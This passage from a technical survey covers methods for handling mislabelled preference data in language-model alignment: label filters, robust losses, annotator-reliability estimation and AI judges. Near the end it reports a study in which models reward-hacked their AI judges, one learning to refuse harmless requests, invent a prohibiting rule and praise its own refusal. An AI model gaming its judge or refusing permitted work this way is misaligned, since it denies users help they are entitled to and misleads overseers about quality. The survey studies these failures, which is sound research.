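The general advantage of removing labels over flipping them is well supported, but the size of the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF, the most dramatic result in the table, is not. Removing the majority's rejects on that dataset gave 8.48, and flipping the same labels gave 3.18. But removing only the pairs that all six models rejected, which are a subset of the majority's rejects, gave 3.27. So removing the most suspect pairs roughly halved the score, while removing some less suspect ones as well raised it far above the baseline. It's hard to see how label quality could explain this. Two other reward models also scored the low runs poorly, so the scoring isn't at fault. Training may have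 gone wrong in those runs for some unrelated reason. With the AI judge and the reward gap, flipping lowered the score far less on the same dataset.

### Weak points in the benchmark

Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without true labels, they can't tell how many bad pairs a filter catches or how many good ones it throws away. They can only train a model on the remaining pairs and see whether it improves.

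A model can improve for other reasons, though. The two prompt filters keep only 6,000 prompts, under 4% of Anthropic-HH, yet models trained on what they keep do much better there than models trained on the full dataset. With one pass over the data, these models also train for under 4% as many steps, which could account for part of the improvement. Removing the same number of pairs at random would help test this, but none of the 13 methods includes that control.

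The experiment also uses reward models both to filter the data and to score the results. The scoring model was not among the six voters, but it may share their biases. If they all give higher scores to a certain length or format, filtering by vote will produce a model that scores well without being more useful. Yeh and Li rescored the results with two more reward models, one of which (QRM) is from the same family as one of the voters. Both gave the majority-filtered model higher scores on three datasets. On UltraFeedback, one scored it slightly higher and the other slightly lower.

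GPT-4o also compared the answers of the filtered and unfiltered models on 200 test prompts. On Anthropic-HH, the model from majority removal won or tied 70.5% of the time, with a sampling error of about ±6 points. A check on 50 of these prompts found high agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators. But the measure counts ties as successes, so two equally good models would both score above 50%, and each would score 67% if a third of comparisons were ties. Even the flipped PKU-SafeRLHF model, with its score of 3.18, won or tied 55% of the time.

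The scores also fluctuate with the removal rate. Removing 10% of HelpSteer2 by reward gap lowered the average from 6.51 to 5.66, while removing 20% brought it back to 6.53. On UltraFeedback, each additional 10% removed lowered the score, although Yeh and Li suggest that the best removal rate is between 20% and 30%. Since scores at neighbouring rates can differ by almost 0.9, majority removal's improvements of 0.14 on UltraFeedback and 0.33 on HelpSteer2 may be noise. Its larger improvements of 1.3 on Anthropic-HH and 2.2 on PKU-SafeRLHF are probably real.

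### Filters and robust losses together

PrefCleanBench also tests whether a robust loss makes cleaning unnecessary, and it doesn't seem to. rDPO, the loss that corrects for a known flip rate, scored below plain DPO on all four uncleaned datasets:

| | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, uncleaned | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| rDPO, uncleaned | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
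| rDPO, after majority removal | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

Cleaning improved rDPO each time, but not enough to match DPO on the uncleaned data. *CompassDPO* found that rDPO beat DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, but it measured performance by unsafe answers and an AI judge's verdicts. Yeh and Li also list a single set of training settings for all the losses, and settings that suit DPO may be too strong for rDPO, which trains harder.

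Across eight losses and four datasets, majority removal raised the average score in 30 of 32 cases. The exceptions were KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the score fell from 3.83 to 3.37, and CPO on HelpSteer2, where it fell from 6.92 to 4.31. Yet GPT-4o judged that the CPO model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 70.5% of its comparisons. A judge should notice a drop that large, so at least one of the two measures must be misleading here.

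### Wrong labels and hard ones

A test may flag a correct label because the model lacks the information needed to predict it. For example, response A may be better than response B because of an interaction between two medicines. A small model that hasn't learned about the interaction will keep ranking B higher, so the test can't distinguish the correct label from a wrong one.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that such difficult pairs are a problem in their own right. They first checked whether a pair's difficulty is stable across training runs. In 40 runs with four models and varying training data, they recorded when each model began to reliably favour the chosen answer in each of 300 test pairs. The models learned the pairs in a very similar order each time.

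Their method, Selective DPO, measures difficulty more cheaply:

1. Split the dataset in half at random, train a model with DPO on each half, and record its loss on each pair in the other half.
2. Do this three times with different splits, which takes six models, and average the three losses for each pair.
3. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss (half of them, for UltraFeedback) and train the final model on these with DPO, from easy to hard.

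A high loss on a held-out pair means that the model's margin is negative, so held-out loss measures nearly the same thing as the reward gap. It improves on the reward gap because no model scores a pair it has trained on, so none can have memorised the label. Gao, Li and colleagues conclude that high-loss pairs are too hard, whereas a reward-gap filter would treat them as mislabelled.

They offer two pieces of evidence for this. First, they flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small dataset, and it didn't help. Most of those labels are therefore unlikely to have been wrong, but half of them could have been, since flipping would then fix as many labels as it broke. The dataset is also known for its quality, so one would expect fewer errors there than elsewhere. Second, on UltraFeedback, which contains known errors, correcting labels with a reward model raised DPO's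 length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score by less than one point.

The other experiment is more convincing. Across three sizes of Qwen-2.5, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Model size doesn't change whether a label is correct. Larger models might also tolerate errors better, but some of the pairs that hurt the small model were evidently useful to the large one.

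On UltraFeedback, Selective DPO raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. Gao, Li and colleagues concede that the method favours longer answers. They chose the 50% cutoff after tests on the same AlpacaEval 2 prompts, but the method also did well on another benchmark, Arena-Hard.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that DPO handles difficult pairs badly but think developers should keep them. Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO on the easy pairs and then trains the model to imitate the chosen answer in the difficult ones, ignoring the rejected answer. When two answers are nearly alike, DPO can lower the probability of both while widening the gap between them. Imitation avoids this because it only raises the probability of the chosen answer. A flipped label should also do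 less harm with imitation, at least on a near tie, because the model would be copying the slightly worse of two similar answers.

"Small margin" here means a small difference between the ratings that language models gave the two answers when the dataset was built, not the margin m of the model in training. The two papers' claims are therefore partly about different pairs. If the language models rated B 8 and A 4 because of B's tone, MixDPO would count the medicine pair as easy despite its wrong label, while Selective DPO might well discard it.

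In the most direct test of the disagreement, Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the easy pairs and then tried three endings: DPO on the difficult pairs, no further training, or imitation. Imitation clearly improved the length-controlled win rate without much effect on the raw one. On other measures the case is less clear. These are their results for the same base model on UltraFeedback:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
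|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

MixDPO easily beats both competitors on AlpacaEval 2 but loses to both on Arena-Hard. It also works only when imitation is used on a small share of the pairs. The results above come from using it on 7,387 pairs, about an eighth of the dataset. When Pang and colleagues used it on half the pairs, the raw win rate fell to 2.6%, below the 10.2% the model had before any preference training.

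MixDPO's comparison with Selective DPO may also have used unsuitable settings for Selective DPO. With an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B as the starting model, Selective DPO had a length-controlled score of 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO. Removing difficult pairs shouldn't harm a model that much. MixDPO shows that a small number of near ties can still be useful, but not that developers should keep the much larger set of pairs that Selective DPO removes.

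### Correcting labels during training

All the filters so far sort the data before the final training run. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, August 2026) sorts the pairs as the model trains. It reinforces the label if it looks clean, using the loss L(m), where m is the margin. It reverses the label if it looks flipped, using L(−m), and pulls the margin towards zero if the pair looks like a tie, using L(−|m|).

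To decide between them, PLC-DPO takes the pair's current margin, subtracts a running average of recent margins, and divides by their standard deviation. The result, z, is positive if the model agrees with the label more than usual and negative if it agrees less. Each state then gets a score, which is a fixed starting value plus

- z/0.55 for clean,
- −z/0.55 for flipped, and
- −|z|/1.15 for a tie.

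PLC-DPO exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to one, which gives the weights for the three losses. If the starting values are equal and z is −2, the flipped state gets over 99% of the weight. PLC-DPO then blends this corrected loss with ordinary DPO, and the correction has more influence when one state clearly dominates. The first 7% of training uses only ordinary DPO because the margins mean little then. The method reuses numbers that DPO already computes, so it takes no longer to run.

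PLC-DPO can reverse a label that matches the model's ranking, because z measures a pair's margin relative to the average. Suppose the margins have a mean and standard deviation of 1, and one pair has a margin of 0.2. Then z is −0.8, and with equal starting values the flipped state gets about 85% of the weight. A correct label on a close pair can easily have a z this low.

The tie state seems to do less than its name suggests. With equal starting values, it can never have the largest weight, because all three states are equal at z = 0 and either the clean or the flipped state has the largest weight at every other z. In MultiPref, the tie state's average weight was 0.10 on pairs that annotators most often called a tie and 0.08 on pairs where they all agreed. Removing the tie state lowered a small Qwen model's average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state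 lowered it to 51.6%.

How well the method finds flipped labels depends on which pairs were flipped. Cho, Ahn and Yun measure this as the chance that a deliberately flipped pair gets a higher flipped weight than an untouched one, so random guessing would score 50%. The method scored 73% when they flipped 20% of labels at random. When they flipped labels on hard pairs, it scored 29% at a flip rate of 5%, 49% at 20% and 59% at 30%. At the 5% rate, then, the method usually rated the flipped labels as more reliable than the untouched ones. A plausible reason is that the model's predictions already contradicted many of the original labels on hard pairs, so flipping those labels would make them match the predictions.

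The paper also compares PLC-DPO with five other methods meant to tolerate or correct for bad labels. Two of them are not described above: RE-PO, which estimates how likely each label is to be right and weights the pair accordingly, and γ-PO, which sets a different target margin for each pair. The table gives average win rates against DPO trained on the same data, as judged by a reward model, so 50% means no improvement. The last column averages over one base model and three test sets, and the other columns average over more.

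| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | Nectar, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| γ-PO | 49.6% | 51.2% | 48.7% | 50.3% |
| Dr.DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 54.3% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 69.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 72.3% |

On UltraFeedback without added flips, four of the six methods did no better than DPO, or only slightly better. This is a useful check on papers that report gains for each new loss. A robust method should already have had errors to correct, because an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of UltraFeedback's labels.

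The paper's list of baselines credits rDPO to a different work, on controlling answer length in DPO. It's unclear which method the researchers ran, so the rDPO row is weak evidence about the loss from Chowdhury and colleagues. ROPO and PLC-DPO performed too similarly on UltraFeedback to rank. When the researchers repeated training with three random seeds, PLC-DPO was slightly ahead of ROPO on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly behind on UltraFeedback's own test prompts.

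PLC-DPO's large lead over DPO on HH-Golden is harder to explain. That dataset should have few wrong labels to correct, because the gap between its chosen and rejected answers is so clear. Some of the method's advantage must come from another effect of the changed loss, and the same could be true on UltraFeedback. The win rate also depends on the judge. On the 80 Vicuna test prompts, PLC-DPO's win rate with Qwen2.5-7B was 76.9% according to the reward model but 61.3% according to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

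PLC-DPO uses the model's own preferences to judge the labels, and Cho, Ahn and Yun acknowledge that this can fail when the model is systematically wrong. Suppose a pharmacist correctly labels answer A as better, but the model prefers B because it has learned to favour friendly answers. Dr.DPO would largely ignore the pharmacist's label, whereas PLC-DPO would train the model to prefer B.

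## Estimating how far to trust each annotator and each label

PLC-DPO reverses the pharmacist's correct label because it ignores who gave each label. Some datasets record who the annotator was, and a developer who knew that the pharmacist is usually right about medicines could keep her label.

An annotator's *reliability* is the probability that they give the label the developer wants. For the medicine pair, that is the label a well-informed expert would give. For a question of tone, it might be the label most users would give. Reliability is different from agreement with the majority, because if a friendly tone misleads most annotators, the pharmacist will often be in the minority and still be the most reliable annotator.

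### Weighing votes by accuracy

Suppose one annotator, who is right 90% of the time, picks A, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, pick B. The probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. If both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability that A is better is 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, even though the majority label is B.

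It would take six annotators with 60% accuracy to outvote the first one. The starting odds matter too. If B had an 80% chance of being better before anyone voted, perhaps because a stronger model wrote it, the same three votes would leave the odds at 50-50.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Developers rarely know how accurate their annotators are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to estimate it for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. In outline:

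1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. Use these accuracies to recompute the probability of each possible true label, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, counting each possible label in proportion to its probability.

This is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for estimating hidden quantities. The full version gives each annotator a *confusion matrix*, which lists how often they choose each label, given the true label. It can therefore represent someone who calls a tie whenever they are unsure.

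Suppose the same three annotators label a very large number of pairs. Majority voting gives initial accuracy estimates of 82%, 76% and 76%, which imply only a 31% chance for A in the disputed case. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", doesn't make A the more likely answer until the sixth round, after which A's probability rises slowly to 80%.

The procedure looks circular, but it works because the agreement rates carry information about accuracy. If two annotators make independent errors, and p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies, then

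2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Here the accurate annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. The left side is therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 for the three pairings. So (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, and p₁ is either 0.9 or 0.1. Only the assumption that annotators usually beat chance rules out 0.1.

The agreement rate between two annotators isn't enough to determine how accurate each one is, because it is a single number and there are two unknown accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran Dawid-Skene on labels from two AI classifiers, starting it from 400 human-labelled examples.

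The method also assumes that an annotator is as accurate on close pairs as on easy ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which sets the chance of a correct label to σ(αβ), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. At β = 0 every annotator has a 50% chance of being correct, so a "mistake" on a near tie is weak evidence of the annotator's ability.

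### Using the estimates in training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses Dawid-Skene to prepare labels for DPO and similar losses. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates the probabilities that A is better, that B is better, and that the pair is a tie. It then trains on the most probable label, dropping the pair if that label is a tie.

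RGPO then scales each pair's loss, and therefore its gradient, by how far reliable annotators agree. An annotator's score is the average of their chances of being right when the truth is A, B or a tie. Ignoring tie votes, RGPO adds up the scores on each side and calculates the share, P, in favour of A. The consensus is

s = 1 + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P),

which is 1 if everyone picked the same answer and 0 if the scores are evenly split. The pair's weight is ½(1 + tanh(s/λ)), where λ controls the steepness. With λ = 1, weights run from 0.5 to 0.88, so an evenly split pair still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

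If the three annotators in the earlier example had scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, A's share would be 43%, even though A has an 80% chance of being better. RGPO would train towards A, but with a weight of 0.51, close to the minimum.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on the helpfulness labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Each table cell gives the win rate without RGPO, then with it. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled.

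| Dataset and loss | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% / 38.3% | 43.7% / 46.6% | 50.8% / 52.0% | 78.2% / 77.1% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% / 63.3% | 36.1% / 37.6% | 73.1% / 80.1% | 82.8% / 85.2% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% / 42.9% | 51.9% / 53.1% | 54.6% / 55.8% | 81.3% / 80.9% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% / 31.8% | 35.0% / 36.7% | 44.3% / 46.4% | 74.8% / 76.9% |
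| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% / 40.3% | 6.1% / 26.1% | 31.0% / 38.5% | 56.7% / 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% / 38.8% | 40.0% / 41.8% | 47.6% / 48.2% | 76.4% / 78.5% |

RGPO improved 32 of 36 results when raw win rates are also counted. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. The largest gain was a partial recovery from failed training. Llama-3-8B scored 36.9% on Arena-Hard before any preference training, fell to 6.1% after SimPO on HelpSteer2, and reached 26.1% with RGPO added. For Qwen2.5-7B, all six HelpSteer2 runs ended below the model's initial 49.1% on AlpacaEval 2.

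Most of the benefit seems to come from the estimated labels rather than the scaled gradients. With DPO on MultiPref, scaling alone raised Llama-3-8B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.6% to 35.8%, the new labels alone raised it to 37.5%, and both together raised it to 38.3%. Simple voting produced ties on 12% of pairs in each dataset, while RGPO labelled 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 as ties and dropped them, so it is partly a filter for contested pairs. Huang and colleagues tested a different filter, dropping the pairs on which annotators had reported the least confidence, and the score was 36.1%. This makes it less likely that any filter would give the same gain, but dropping pairs with split votes would have been a closer comparison.

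HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so RGPO uses each label's position in the record. It treats everyone who gave the first label on some pair as one annotator, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on up to the sixth. If many people share a position, their careful and careless labels are mixed together. Scoring habits did differ across the six positions, and estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. But the later positions exist only for pairs with extra annotators, so they may cover a different mix of pairs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution may add noise. The HelpSteer2 results are weak evidence that knowing who gave a label helps.

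MultiPref identifies its 227 annotators. Their average estimated reliability was 0.65, and most of those below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs. It's unclear how far these scores measure carefulness, because Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreement in MultiPref to taste. Huang and colleagues present RGPO as a remedy for subjective tasks in which people have different standards, but a careful annotator with unusual taste will get a low score because the method has no other way to explain their labels.

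### When each pair has only one label

Dawid-Skene needs several people to label the same items, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, instead check each label against the model being trained. They first called their method Latent Collective Preference Optimization, then renamed it RE-PO, the name used in the PLC-DPO comparison.

Let η be the annotator's reliability, m the model's margin, and w the probability that the label is right. Then

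log(w/(1 − w)) = log(η/(1 − η)) + m.

When the model's margin is zero, a label from someone who is right 90% of the time has a 90% chance of being right. If the margin is −3, against the label, that chance falls to 31%. At the same margin, the chance is 7% for an annotator who is right 60% of the time and 83% for a pharmacist who is right 99% of the time. Unlike Dr.DPO or PLC-DPO, this method can therefore keep a surprising label from a trusted source.

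Training alternates between two steps. The first computes w for each label. The second trains the language model on wL(m) + (1 − w)L(−m) and sets each annotator's η to the average w of their labels. In practice, η moves a tenth of the way towards the average in each new batch.

Cao and colleagues prove that η converges to the true reliability if the model's preferences already match the true ones, which is the same kind of condition as in FA-DPO's proofs. They also simulated annotators by making a copy of UltraFeedback for each one, with different amounts of random noise. The estimates closely tracked how often each copy agreed with GPT-4o.

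The data in the main 2025 experiments didn't identify annotators, so the method treated all the labels as coming from one person. This makes it equivalent to FA-DPO's loss with a single flip rate, 1 − η, that training estimates. It beat the ordinary version of each loss in all 24 comparisons, across four losses, two models and three scores. The largest gain in length-controlled score was for DPO on Mistral-7B, from 28.5% to 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

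That gain depends heavily on the starting value of η, which was 0.9. With 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the score was between 30.9% and 31.4%, so more than half of the improvement disappeared. This sensitivity may explain why RE-PO did no better than plain DPO on unaltered data when other researchers ran it for the PLC-DPO comparison.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, instead look for careless annotators without examining the answers at all. They generate the two answers with two different models, one stronger than the other. Careful people should prefer the stronger model about as often as everyone else does, while someone clicking at random will prefer it half the time. In their model, the probability that a person picks the stronger model's answer is

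½ + attentiveness × (stronger model's win rate − ½),

where attentiveness runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. If the win rate is 74%, a fully attentive person picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and a half-attentive one 62%. An EM algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across people and then how attentive each person is likely to be, and the developer keeps only the labels from the more attentive ones.

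Annotators' picks alone don't determine how attentive they are. If everyone picks the stronger model 60% of the time, its win rate may be 60% with everyone attentive, or 100% with everyone's attentiveness at 0.2. Cai and Li propose estimating the win rate independently from a few tens of labels by engineers or language experts. That may be too few if the models are close, since 50 labels leave a sampling error of about 7 percentage points.

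A test of the filter used 400 simulated people with 50 labels each, with a reward model's choices standing in for those of attentive annotators. Keeping the 80% of people the filter rated most attentive raised the DPO-trained model's win rate against the model before training by 1 to 6 points. When the same model wrote both answers, the win rate was 59% with or without the filter, although filtering by true attentiveness would have given 67%.

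Those simulated annotators behaved exactly as the method assumes. A real annotator might label carefully but prefer short answers, and so choose the weaker model's answer half the time. The filter would then discard their labels as random.

### Adding a few trusted labels

A small set of labels known to be correct provides a standard that doesn't depend on agreement. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) uses such a set to estimate how unreliable the feedback on each answer is. It works on single answers marked good or bad, such as with a thumbs up or down, and not on pairs. Each answer x has two noise ratios: μ(x) is the chance that a good answer gets a bad mark, and ν(x) is the chance that a bad answer gets a good one.

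A small network guesses both ratios for every answer. CleanRM writes a good mark as r = 1 and a bad mark as r = 0, and converts each into an estimate of the true label:

(r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).

If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3, a good mark becomes 1.17 and a bad mark becomes −0.5. These values are correct on average. A truly good answer gets a good mark 90% of the time, so its average is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 1. For a truly bad answer, the average is 0.

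To improve the network's guesses of μ and ν, CleanRM compares the answers with converted marks to those with trusted labels. It uses *optimal transport*, which matches the first set to the second with the least total mismatch. The mismatch between two answers is larger if their labels differ or if the answers are far apart in a language model's internal representation. The network adjusts μ and ν to lower the total mismatch. If people often approve of friendly, wrong medical answers, but similar answers are labeled bad in the trusted set, the total falls when ν rises for that kind of answer.

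Finally, CleanRM trains a reward model on a corrected loss. Let ℓ₁ be the ordinary loss if the answer is good and ℓ₀ the loss if it is bad. The corrected loss is

- [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀]/(1 − μ − ν) for a good mark, and
- [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁]/(1 − μ − ν) for a bad mark.

If both ratios equal ε everywhere, this correction has the same form as rDPO's correction for a global flip rate. Its average equals the loss on clean labels if the ratios are right and μ + ν is below 1. The second condition means that a good answer must be more likely to get a good mark than a bad answer of the same kind. The correction can therefore work even if 60% of people approve of friendly, wrong answers, as long as more than 60% approve of similar answers that are right.

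Pan and colleagues' proof that CleanRM finds the true ratios requires trusted examples close to every kind of answer, good and bad. Without trusted labels on drug interactions, the proof does not cover the medicine question. The trusted answers should also be a representative sample, because optimal transport matches the whole of one set to the whole of the other. Pan and colleagues suggest getting trusted labels from targeted expert audits, but an audit that concentrated on suspicious answers would distort the match.

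Their experiments satisfied these conditions fairly well. They treated the labels in three public datasets as correct, kept 5% of them as the trusted set, and flipped some of the rest at rates that depended on the answer. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average label. TrainRef, the strongest of the 20 competing methods by this measure, also uses trusted labels.

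| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one global ratio | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM's lead over TrainRef is small on UltraFeedback, and two other competing methods had a lower mean absolute error on all three datasets. The benefit of separate ratios is large, but the researchers designed the noise to vary by answer. Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. On HarmBench, a set of attempts to provoke harmful answers, it gave safe replies 66.5% of the time with the uncorrected reward model, 74.9% with TrainRef and 79.4% with CleanRM. An AI judge counted any refusal as safe, so a model that refused too much would also score well.

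### When annotators share a bias

Suppose a pharmacist and four other annotators label 1,000 pairs of medical answers. The pharmacist labels 95% of them correctly, while the other four each label 70% correctly because a friendly tone misleads them all on the same 300 pairs.

Dawid-Skene estimates the four annotators' accuracy at 100% because they always agree with one another, and the pharmacist's at 68% because she agrees with them on 68% of pairs. It then uses the group's label for every pair, including the 300 the group got wrong. More rounds don't help because the estimates are already consistent with each other, and recruiting more annotators like the four would reinforce the error.

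The four annotators violate the assumption of conditional independence, which *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states as the requirement that annotators' errors be independent once the true label is fixed. If each made independent errors 30% of the time, all four would be wrong together on 0.8% of pairs, not 30%. The method takes their agreement as evidence of accuracy because, under independence, only accuracy could explain it.

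Checking labels against the model has the same weakness if the model learned from those labels. Suppose the model contradicts every one of the pharmacist's labels with a margin of −3. If RE-PO's estimate of her reliability starts at 90% and the margins don't change, one full update lowers the estimate to 31% and the next lowers it to 2%. RE-PO then trains the model towards the opposite of nearly all her labels.

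*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) describes some extensions of Dawid-Skene that allow for groups of similar annotators or for correlated behaviour. These can avoid counting four annotators' correlated labels as four independent votes. But if four annotators agree and one disagrees, the labels look the same whether the four share a mistake or are experts and the other annotator is careless, so no analysis of the labels alone can show which side is right. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising emotions, accordingly presents its fitted reliabilities as model estimates, not independent measures of accuracy.

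Outside labels can supply the missing information. If a drug-safety reference settled 50 randomly chosen pairs, the pharmacist would be right on about 47 and each of the others on about 35, which is enough to reverse their ranking. But even with the true accuracies of 95% and 70%, treating the votes as independent would give the pharmacist's answer only a 39% chance of being right when all four others disagree with her, because their shared mistake is counted four times. Treating the four as a single vote raises that chance to 89%. The same 50 pairs would justify this, since they would show that the four make their mistakes on the same pairs.

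The outside labels also have to cover the situations in which the bias occurs. The four annotators would look reliable in an audit of ordinary medical questions that contained no friendly, wrong answers. The people who provide the outside labels also mustn't share the bias. If they too skim past the bad advice, their labels will agree with the group's.

On questions of taste, outside labels can measure reliability only after the developer has decided whose preference the model should learn.

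## Combining human labels with judgements by AI models

A hurried annotator who labels 100 pairs like the medicine pair will miss the bad advice in some of them, and another hurried annotator will mostly miss it in different ones, so asking more people helps. If each is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 92% of the time. But an AI judge that favours friendly answers makes the same mistake on the same pairs however often a developer asks it, so the majority of 11 verdicts from that judge is little more accurate than a single verdict.

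But AI labels cost far less than human ones. Developers can combine the two kinds of label in four ways:

- **Replacement.** The AI judge labels everything.
- **Routing.** Each pair goes either to a person or to the judge.
- **Correction.** The judge labels everything, and people label a random sample that shows how far its labels are off on average.
- **Mutual revision.** People and models check and replace each other's work.

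### Errors that repeat

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the better-looking answer is the worse one. The judges agreed with the human labels 48.3% of the time, slightly below chance. The median judge scored 89% on the benchmark's easy part, so the low figure is specific to cases where appearance and quality conflict, as in the medicine pair.

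AI judges also tend to favour an answer for its position, so developers often run each comparison twice with the order swapped and average the results. Here, this lowered agreement to 45.6%, because position bias had partly hidden the judges' bias towards long answers. Always picking the first answer scores about 50% on a balanced test, while always picking the longer answer would score about 20% on this one, since always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9%.

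Mixing different judges probably wouldn't have helped much either. The 50 judges came from 21 model families, and 72% of them scored below chance.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained a small classifier on each judge's internal activations, using human labels. It reached 84.6% on the adversarial pairs, and 68.6% after they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. The judges' activations therefore contained information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect, and a few human labels could recover it. The benefit is much smaller on ordinary data such as Anthropic-HH, where the classifier scored 55.5%, slightly worse than the 58.2% from averaging the two orders.

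### Replacing people altogether

An AI judge's errors matter more in training than in a one-off evaluation, because the model in training can learn to exploit them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, that gpt-oss-120b gave to answers. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others, called reasoning judges, were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning to write out their own first. The researchers then used each judge to train language models by reinforcement learning for up to 1,200 steps, and had gpt-oss-120b score the trained models' answers.

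On a fixed set of answers, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters and a reasoning judge with 4 billion agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally closely, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.878 and 0.859 respectively.

In training, they led to very different results. With non-reasoning judges, the language models eventually came close to the maximum score from the judge used to train them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. Larger judges delayed it but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the reference model didn't prevent it either. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge written criteria for every prompt raised its alpha to 0.897, but the language models still exploited the judge.

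With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, and rose fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the answers, they found that one of the models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that prohibited them, and add text approving of its own refusal. It did this consistently in the 100 or so answers they inspected. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against this pattern, but it still gave these answers high scores.

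The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2% and just below o3's 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, but a version trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses scored 86.2% on them.

When the language model was trained with reasoning judges that hadn't learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, it learned ordinary reward hacking and got low scores from gpt-oss-120b. Plausibly, the other reasoning judges had copied gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, and the language model found weaknesses that they shared. The study used no human labels, so we can't tell from it how either kind of judge compares with people. But a person who asked for a short essay and got a refusal would have noticed the problem.

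The experiment also shows why a judge's error rate on existing answers is a poor measure of how safe it is to use in training. If a judge overrates a very rare kind of answer, its measured error rate is tiny, but reinforcement learning then makes that kind of answer common.

### Sending each pair to a person or a judge

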